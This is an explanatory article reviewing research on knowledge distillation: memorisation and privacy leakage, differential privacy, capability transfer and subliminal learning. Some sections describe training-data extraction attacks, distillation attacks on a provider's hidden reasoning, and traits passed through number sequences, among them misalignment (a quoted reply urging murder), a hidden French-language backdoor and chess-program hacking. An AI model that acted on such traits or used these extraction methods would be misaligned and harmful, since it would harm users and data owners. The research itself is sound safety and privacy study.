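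Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion about hard distillation. The teacher models trained on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then retranslated the source sentences to produce training data for the students. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations than baseline models trained directly on those translations.

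An exact match can be a correct translation, so Dankers and Raunak also used a stricter measure. They cut off at least a quarter of the source sentence and checked whether the model still produced the full translation. One student turned the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team" into "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" without seeing the part about football. Among the sentences that a model reproduced, students produced the full translation from a shortened source 57% more often than baselines did.

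The two results may differ because different amounts of original text reached the student. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original translations exactly, so that share of the students' training targets was original text. In the Meta experiment, the teacher reproduced only 0.33% of the continuations. Hard distillation is therefore likely to pass on more of the original text in tasks with a narrow range of correct answers, such as translation, than in open-ended writing.

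### When the student never sees the teacher's data

Other studies keep the two sets of training data separate, but most of them measure something weaker than copying. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. Success can still do harm, even though it doesn't reveal the record's text. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

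In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this on small models, mainly ones that classify images and tabular data. They removed near-duplicate images shared by the teacher's and student's data, then trained many copies of both models, with and without each target record, to learn what difference the record made. They used those differences to guess whether a record was in the teacher's training data. This attack was less successful on average against the student than against the teacher, but for 5% of the images, its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points.

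One target was a photograph of a red parrot. The attack used predictions for ten other images to infer whether the teacher had trained on the photograph, and was right 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Only two of the ten images showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot scored them as slightly more bird-like. The student learned those scores, much as Hinton's student learned about the digit 3 from images of other digits.

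Higher temperatures made this attack slightly more successful but reduced copying in Borkar and colleagues' experiments. These findings are compatible because flattening the probabilities weakens the training signal for an exact token. It also makes small differences between unlikely answers more visible, and those differences are the evidence of membership.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, extended the test to language models. They split 11,000 Dolly examples evenly between teacher and student and tried six distillation methods. They measured each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the training data above a non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The best attacks on the teachers scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The best attacks on the students scored between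 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. Smaller students revealed less, but they also performed worse.

Hard distillation was among the leakiest methods, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers included sentences from its private data. Their evidence on copying is weaker. They state that students memorise 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorises, but they measured the share of samples for which both models reproduced the same number of tokens, which could be well below the full 32 tested. Creative writing was the easiest to identify as training data, while students reproduced more tokens of classification and question-answering examples.

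*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of on-policy distillation in which the teacher scores the student's answers with access to a confidential reference answer, such as a doctor's notes on a case, that the student doesn't see. The attack samples new answers from the student and looks for tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record. In one experiment, only about 7% of tokens passed this test, but they were enough for the attack to work. Its average AUC across 15 students was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attacks. However, the students had trained on the questions, so the attack may partly detect those rather than the hidden answers.

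These studies show that a student can contain evidence about data it was not trained on. They provide much less evidence that it can reproduce that data. The attacks generally require the candidate record and similar data to train comparison models.

### Getting the content without the exact words

Exact-match tests also miss cases where a student learns the substance of a training example but words it differently. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in post-training data, the examples developers use after pre-training to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. Companies often keep these examples secret because they are expensive to produce.

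During post-training, chat models learn special markers that show where a user's message begins. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers and let it continue. It wrote a user's question and then an answer, often close to an example in its training data. They generated a million of these texts and searched the 939,000 training examples for the nearest match to each, using a second model that scores how similar texts are in meaning.

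One generated maths problem had the same numbers, correct answer and working as a real example, but different wrong options. Its similarity to the real example was 0.986 in meaning but only 0.699 in spelling, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for a near-copy. The researchers estimate that comparisons of spelling miss at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data. A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long verbatim passage, because a model that has learned a common type of exercise will write problems similar to many training questions.

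The difference hardly matters to someone who wants the data to train a model. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most tests it came close to a model trained on the real data, though it was much worse at following precise instructions. They conclude that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's original dataset. The method requires control over the markers, which anyone with the weights has but customers of a closed service normally don't. Those customers can still ask their own questions, but they would have to find the right topics themselves.

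### Synthetic data in place of sensitive records

A hospital that can't share patient notes might fine-tune a model on them, use it to generate artificial notes, and send those abroad. This is hard distillation with a private teacher. The artificial notes don't have to correspond to real patients, but they can still contain parts of real notes.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured the risk with canaries, texts that researchers plant in training data so they can look for traces later. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles with canaries added, most often repeating each one 12 or 16 times. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text generated by the model could identify which ordinary-looking canaries had been in the training data with an AUC of up to 0.74. Attacks on the model itself scored above 0.9. A canary had to appear 8 to 16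 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

The traces were mostly small changes to which words appeared together. A typical 50-word canary contains 47 four-word sequences. About 4.9 of them appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary had been in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it had not. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared.

Very unusual canaries, such as strings of random words, were the easiest to detect in the model but the hardest to detect in its output. The model had memorised them, but an ordinary request for a film review was unlikely to make it produce them. A random-looking account number may therefore remain in a weight file without appearing in the synthetic data made from it. On the film reviews, the canaries most exposed in the output had a normal opening and an unusual ending. Many real records have that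 form, such as a medical note with a standard heading followed by one patient's details.

Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a small artificial one. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct real samples from the artificial dataset. The attack's results don't carry over directly to model distillation, which has a similar name but trains a student on a teacher's answers.

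### Differential privacy

Failing to find a real record in synthetic data doesn't prove that a better attack would fail too. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack. It compares two possible datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure *M* that turns a dataset into a published output is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

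$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The published text must be almost as likely without any given person's record as with it. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

Suppose a hospital has 200,000 records, and its synthetic notes would have a one-in-a-million chance of linking Anna's name to a particular disease even if her record were left out. Suppose δ is 1.5 in a million, about what a common rule gives for a dataset this size. The table shows the highest chance of that link the guarantee allows if her record is included.

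| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest chance with Anna's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.2 in a million |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup> | No limit |

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model that writes the synthetic text. They cap how much any single record can adjust the weights, then add random noise to the combined adjustment. The privacy guarantee also covers anything others later do with the text, including training a student model on it abroad.

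Differential privacy has practical gaps. If each record is one note and a patient has 20 notes, the effective ε for that patient is 20 times as large. By design, information that appears in many people's records can still pass through. The guarantee covers only the private records, so the model may still reproduce text it memorised in pre-training.

### The cost in quality

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowledge survives this protection. Earlier tests often checked whether a model trained on synthetic text could do things that current models can do without such training, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one. Liu and colleagues instead wrote about 200,000 texts describing an invented world of fictional creatures, and collected recent news articles. They used Google's Gemma 3 4B to write synthetic versions, trained a fresh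 copy of the same model on them, and asked it factual questions. Because the same model filled both roles, any new knowledge had to come from the texts and not from a stronger teacher.

| Training text | Creature facts found in about 200 texts | Creature facts found in one text | News facts found in at least 200 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| Real texts | 96.4% | 5.0% | 70.4% |
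| Synthetic, unprotected | 92.5% | 2.1% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 0.8% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text generated without differential privacy passed on nearly everything that the real texts repeated often. For facts that appeared in only one text, it passed on about 30% of the small accuracy gain from training on the real texts. Differential privacy removed that leak, but also most of the common knowledge. Even ε = 100, which gives almost no formal guarantee, reduced accuracy on one-text facts to the level of a model with no training on the subject. Actual leakage can be far lower than the formal limit, which describes the worst case.

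The synthetic creature texts still resembled the originals overall when protected. Their score on MAUVE, which measures this resemblance from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 without protection to 0.73 at ε = 10, while accuracy fell from 92.5% to 3.9%. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect that the cap on adjustments caused the drop in accuracy, because names and numbers are hard to predict and so need the largest adjustments. Training a model directly on the real texts with the same protection gave similarly poor results, so most of the loss occurs before the model writes anything.

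They also tried Private Evolution, which uses the private data only to choose among texts the model writes, without changing the model's weights. It scored 0.2% on the creature facts with a smaller Gemma model, since a model can't generate facts it has never encountered.

Newer methods may narrow the gap. *DP-RFT* (2026) rewards a model for writing text that resembles the private data, without showing it individual records, and outperforms a version of Private Evolution. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) also reports generating text closer to the private data than earlier methods do. However, one of its measures is MAUVE, which stayed fairly high in the creature experiment when nearly all the facts were gone. A hospital choosing among these methods would need to test whether a model trained on the synthetic notes still learns the medical facts the hospital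 wants to share.

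## Which capabilities pass through a model's outputs

Students copy little of their teacher's training text, but they can learn to solve many of the same problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this with R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 pieces of text from R1 and a related model. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, then scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On graduate-level science questions, however, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%, so small students can evidently become very good at some things and stay mediocre at others.

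### What a worked solution adds to an answer

Much of the mathematics on the web leaves out the working or contains mistakes in it. A teacher model can write out every step for as many problems as the developer wants. Where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, the developer can also discard solutions that get it wrong. The student model then learns to predict each small step from the steps before it, which is far easier than predicting the answer directly from the question.

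DeepSeek published one of its training examples in full. The positive numbers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>* add up to 17, and *S<sub>n</sub>* is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

For exactly one *n*, *S<sub>n</sub>* is a whole number, and the task is to find that *n*. The teacher's written reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle with short sides 2*k* − 1 and *a<sub>k</sub>*, so the sum is the length of a path made of *n* sloping segments.
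2. The path moves 17 units across and 1 + 3 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*² units up.
3. Calculus shows that the path is shortest when each *a<sub>k</sub>* is proportional to 2*k* − 1, which gives *S<sub>n</sub>* = √(*n*⁴ + 289).
4. "Wait, that seems too simplified." The text goes back over the earlier steps and finds no error.
5. If *S<sub>n</sub>* is a whole number *m*, then (*m* − *n*²)(*m* + *n*²) = 289. The two factors must be 1 and 289, or 17 and 17. The second pair would make *n* zero, so *m* = 145 and *n* = 12.
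6. As a check, 12⁴ + 17² = 21,025, which is 145².

To build the dataset, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct responses. It also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. In each finished example, the question is the prompt, and the student learns to predict the reasoning and the shorter, tidier solution that follows it.

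The mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens. The answer "12" takes up one or two of them, and nearly all the rest show how to reach it. For instance, the student has to treat a surprisingly simple result as a reason to recheck in order to predict step 4, and factor a difference of two squares to predict step 5. The same techniques will often work on problems with different numbers.

The whole dataset comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 17 gigabytes of text. DeepSeek says creating it cost $10,000 in computing time. The training that first produced this kind of reasoning cost $202,000 for an earlier model, R1-Zero, on top of the much larger expense of pre-training.

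### Imitation compared with practice

R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating a teacher model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful responses more probable. DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level this way. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained a second copy only on the R1 dataset.

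| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Student of R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The student did better on every test, with the widest margins where there was the most room to improve. The two models had the same starting model but different training problems, and the comparison covers only one reinforcement learning recipe.

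*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) used the same mathematics questions for both methods and got the opposite result. Across several small models, reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than hard distillation in almost every case. The choice of teacher probably explains much of the disagreement. The teacher in this paper was usually a 14-billion-weight model already trained on this kind of problem, while R1 has 671 billion weights and could solve much harder problems than its students could.

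Javaheri and colleagues got their best results, on models of up to 3 billion weights, from distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone improved first-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation did more to raise the share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts. Distillation seems to give the student new methods that it uses unreliably until it practices them through reinforcement learning.

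Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts during training, as DeepSeek's models did for each question, it has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct solution that training can reward. If imitation first raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%. DeepSeek did not train its student models this way but noted that doing so could improve them substantially, so the scores in the table probably understate what a determined developer could get from the same text.

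### A thousand examples

Useful datasets can be much smaller than DeepSeek's. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it keep working and raised its score to 17, compared with Gemini's 18.

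The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and removed every one that either of two Qwen models could answer. From the remainder they chose a thousand across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Training on a random thousand gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen thousand.

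Only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions in the final set were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones to teach the student the process of reasoning. A thousand solutions, nearly half of them wrong, can't contain much new mathematics, so the student had probably acquired most of what it needed in pre-training but didn't routinely work at length and check its own work.

The value of a set of outputs seems to depend heavily on the model that receives it. When DeepSeek trained several models on the same dataset, Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0%, slightly less than a Qwen student half its size. Larger datasets also seem to help on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student scored well above the 50.0% that *s1* reached without the added "Wait", though the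 DeepSeek student also had a stronger teacher.

### Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many pairs of teachers and students, with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, to find a formula for how good a student will be. They measured each model by its next-token loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. Their formula is

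$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-a}\,\bigl(1+r^{1/f}\bigr)^{-cf}\,\bigl(A\,N_S^{-\alpha}+B\,D_S^{-\beta}\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

Here *L<sub>S</sub>* is the student's loss and *L<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's. The student has *N<sub>S</sub>* weights and trains on *D<sub>S</sub>* tokens, and $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The ratio *r* is *L<sub>T</sub>* divided by the product of $\widetilde{L}_S$ and a constant, so it falls as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could learn alone. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

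The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The last bracket makes the shortfall smaller when the student is larger or trains on more text. The two factors before it make the shortfall larger when the teacher is better, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore helps only until the shortfall grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. Beyond that point, a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. That point depends on how well the student could have learned without a teacher.

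The formula predicted losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough text or computing power. Distillation is the better choice when the budget is limited and a suitable teacher already exists. A company that buys another company's outputs is in roughly that position, since someone else has paid to train the teacher. But the formula describes soft distillation on web text, and the buyer normally gets only the teacher's text. Skill at a particular task may also behave differently from average loss.

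Experiments from 2026 test particular skills. The cleanest, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), trained students with under a billion weights to summarise articles. Each learned from one of two teachers of equal size, only one of which was a reasoning model. On a checklist of summary quality, the reasoning teacher scored 88.6 and its student 75.1, while the other teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9. The non-reasoning teacher's student did no better than the same model without this training, so the whole improvement here depended on the better teacher. Much of the difference came from how specific the summaries' main lessons were.

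A more capable model isn't always a better teacher, though. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 235 and 671 billion weights often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. The capacity gap could explain why pairing R1 with a student of only 3 billion weights often gave poor results, but not why teachers from an unrelated model family also tended to do badly. The way a teacher writes may be too unfamiliar to the student.

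*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers similar evidence. A later version of the student model worked well as its teacher for code and mathematics, but four runs pairing two other students with less similar teachers produced no clear gain in average score. The runs were very short, so they can't rule out a benefit from longer training.

*TraceForge* (2026) reports the largest effect of writing style. Two sets of training examples for coding had identical answers from an OpenAI model but different written reasoning. Students trained on one set scored about 59% and 60% on two programming tests, while students trained on the other scored about 4% (6 of 164 problems) and 7%. The worse reasoning may have damaged skills the students already had, so the difference of more than 50 points probably overstates how much the better reasoning taught.

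### Style, methods and facts

Two years before R1, the evidence looked much less favourable to imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

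The raters had been judging mostly style. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, a student model trained on ChatGPT's outputs gave an answer with the same layout as ChatGPT's, including an opening overview and a closing summary, but got all of the content wrong. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should focus on building better base models.

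Later work by DeepSeek and by Muennighoff and colleagues overturned part of this, showing that text from a teacher can greatly improve a student's problem solving. Both used hard problems with full working, whereas the 2023 study used everyday chat, and both started from much stronger models, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. The distinction between style and skill has also become less clear, because writing out each step and rechecking odd results is a style of writing that also helps a model get the right answer.

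The importance of the starting model has held up well, as has the same study's finding that narrow imitation works far better than broad imitation. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Training on around 100,000 answers on many subjects had given no benefit on the same test.

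Facts don't generalize the way methods do. A student that has learned to factor a difference of squares can use the method on problems the teacher was never given, but learning one country's capital doesn't help it name another's. In hard distillation, a fact reaches the student only if the teacher writes it down or the student can infer it from something else. Facts do pass when the outputs repeat them often enough, as in the experiment with invented creatures. Someone who wanted a teacher's general knowledge would therefore have to ask about one subject after another. In *TraceForge*, five training sets produced coding scores more than 60 points apart but left scores on three knowledge tests within 1.6 points of each other.

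Soft distillation can be weak on facts for a different reason. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a student with 1 billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. Adding a teacher's probabilities improved the student's reasoning, but with every distillation setting they tried, it recalled facts less well than after ordinary training. When they trained a student from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall.

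Differences in the teacher's confidence explain this result. Its probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens in mathematical text and more spread out in general web text, and its top choice was more often right when they were concentrated. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth of the test where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least confident. Most of the facts the student had not learned were ones on which the teacher had low confidence. On the hardest of these, distillation pushed the student towards the right token about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

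He and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using the teacher only on tokens where it was confident. With a teacher of 7 billion weights, the student's reasoning scores were 71% higher than with ordinary training, and its factual recall was one percentage point lower. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders rarely get.

### Tasks with many steps

Agents are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as clicking through a website. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on six websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. They then trained a Qwen student with 9 billion weights on the 2,322 attempts that a judge model marked as successful. The last column below gives the share of the original gap between student and teacher that the training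 closed.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on the training websites | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| Basic tasks in unfamiliar business software | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| Longer tasks in the same business software | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |

The second row is good evidence that the student learned something general. The business software looks nothing like the training websites, but filling in its forms and filtering its lists takes similar skills. Hazardous skills can spread too. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that safeguards on a leading model don't fully prevent its outputs from making an open-weight model more capable at harmful tasks.

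The quality of the teacher also mattered here. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, succeeded on 17% to 53% of the tasks, depending on the website, compared with 69% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash's attempts were longer, so they produced more training steps (22,707 compared with 16,353), but students trained on Flash's steps still did substantially worse than those trained on Pro's.

Long tasks are harder to pass on partly because errors add up. The attempts in the training data averaged seven steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish seven steps without a mistake 70% of the time, but 30 steps only 21% of the time. The student also learned only from the teacher's successes, which offer little guidance on how to recover from its own mistakes. Practice would probably help, as it does in mathematics.

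Lù and Reddy attribute the student's weak result on longer tasks to its size. An untrained Qwen model three times as large matched the student on the training websites but scored 18.9% on the longer tasks, nearly twice the student's score.

### What hiding the reasoning removes

Muennighoff and colleagues could collect Gemini's reasoning because Google's service returned it. Providers now commonly show only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and some developers seem eager to get the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that the Chinese company Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

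In the problem about *S<sub>n</sub>*, a customer who saw only the tidy solution would still learn the formula √(*n*⁴ + 289) and the factors 1 and 289, but not why 17 and 17 fail. The solution also leaves out the doubt in step 4 and the final check, which are the habits that the student models of R1 and Gemini seem to have gained most from.

Written reasoning in the training data also helped on web tasks. When Lù and Reddy tested the parts of their method separately, they measured a gain from including the reasoning and another from filtering out failed attempts.

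Reasoning can also be too brief to teach well. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with nearly the same accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. That teacher's student scored 56.88%, while the other's scored 58.96%. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker one still needs. The right length probably depends on the task, because Lù and Reddy got better training data when they limited how long Gemini reasoned before each click.

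A developer cannot always replace missing reasoning by having a model invent reasoning that leads to a known answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled work by Lee and colleagues in which such after-the-fact explanations made distillation worse, even when the answers were correct.

Seeing the teacher's reasoning may be a disadvantage for some tasks. *EKLAV* (2026) compared students that learned to judge relevance from the teacher's full reasoning with students that learned from its answers alone. Those trained on the reasoning tended to state a verdict early, as the teacher did, and sometimes contradicted it later. When students were trained on answers alone, their reasoning was much more closely related to their final verdict. Judging relevance takes far fewer steps than solving a competition problem, so a student that sees only the answers misses less of the working.

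Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries still carry much of the useful signal, so showing them to customers gives much of it away.

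## Traits that pass unseen, and abilities that stay behind

DeepSeek's student models learned mathematics from worked problems. A student model can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

### Learning to like owls from numbers

The basic experiment has five steps:

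1. Instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Give it short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and ask it to continue each one.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

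Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The student became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the student replied, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article.

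Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and a Qwen model of 7 billion weights. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and in 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, so training on numbers did not by itself have an effect. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, it chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. Training on the same teacher's answers to medical questions also passed on the preference, but less strongly (34.3%).

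The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student that could adjust all its weights named cats 3% of the time. Another named cats 87% of the time when trained with the smallest version of LoRA, a common method that needs less computation and restricts how the weights can change. The *Nature* paper had prompted a dispute over whether the effect depends on LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that it does. But Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer without LoRA when they used 500,000 sequences.

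A favourite animal is a simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, a team that includes three of the original authors, tried harder ones:

- **Counting letters.** They trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. The teacher scored 95.2%.
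- **A backdoor.** They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name.
- **Cheating.** They altered a teacher so that it would hack a chess program to avoid losing. Its students, also trained on numbers, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

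The backdoor and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Outsiders can rarely get these probabilities. The backdoor also transferred through plain text, but that took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17.0%.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start from identical weights and the student takes one small training step. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that this step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways, whatever input the student trains on.

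The reason takes only a few lines. Call the shared starting weights *θ*<sub>0</sub>. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change in the weights, Δ. On any input *x*, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student, still at *θ*<sub>0</sub>, sees the gap *J*Δ between its outputs and the teacher's. If it minimises the squared gap with a step of size *η*, its weights change by

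$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for *x*, and the argument holds whether or not *x* concerns the trait.

Suppose a model has two weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, that both start at 0. Its owl score, 3*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>, measures its preference for owls. Training on owls moves the teacher's weights to (3, 1), which gives it an owl score of 10. On an unrelated question, the model's output is *w*<sub>1</sub> + 2*w*<sub>2</sub>, so the teacher outputs 5 and the student, whose weights are still (0, 0), outputs 0. With *η* = 0.1, one training step on this question moves the student's weights to (0.5, 1). Its owl score is now 2.5, a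 quarter of the teacher's, although it never trained on owls.

If the student starts at (0, 4) instead, its output on the unrelated question is 8, which is 3 too high. The same rule then moves it to (−0.3, 3.4), and its owl score falls from 4 to 2.5. The gap between the two models mostly reflects their different starting points, and closing it can strengthen or weaken the trait. In real networks, a given weight also has different effects in two separately trained models, so the student's table *J* no longer matches the teacher's and the second equation no longer contains a square.

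Li and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had extra outputs that played no part in recognising digits, and they trained a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then recognised 75.16% of real digits, while one with different starting weights recognised 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

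The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a similar digit experiment from start to finish. About 78% of the student's steps overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, though the average overlap was tiny. When they removed that overlap from each step, accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer in small networks weakened when the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared start.

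Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction as it processes text, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference. In another model, the direction that corresponds to cats is different and affects the text differently. This explanation may be incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reproduce their students' letter counting with a single shift of this kind.

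### Models with different origins

Dubiński and colleagues also trained Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from the letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model. Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for exceptions more systematically in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that differ in known ways, trained many students on number sequences, and counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

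| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
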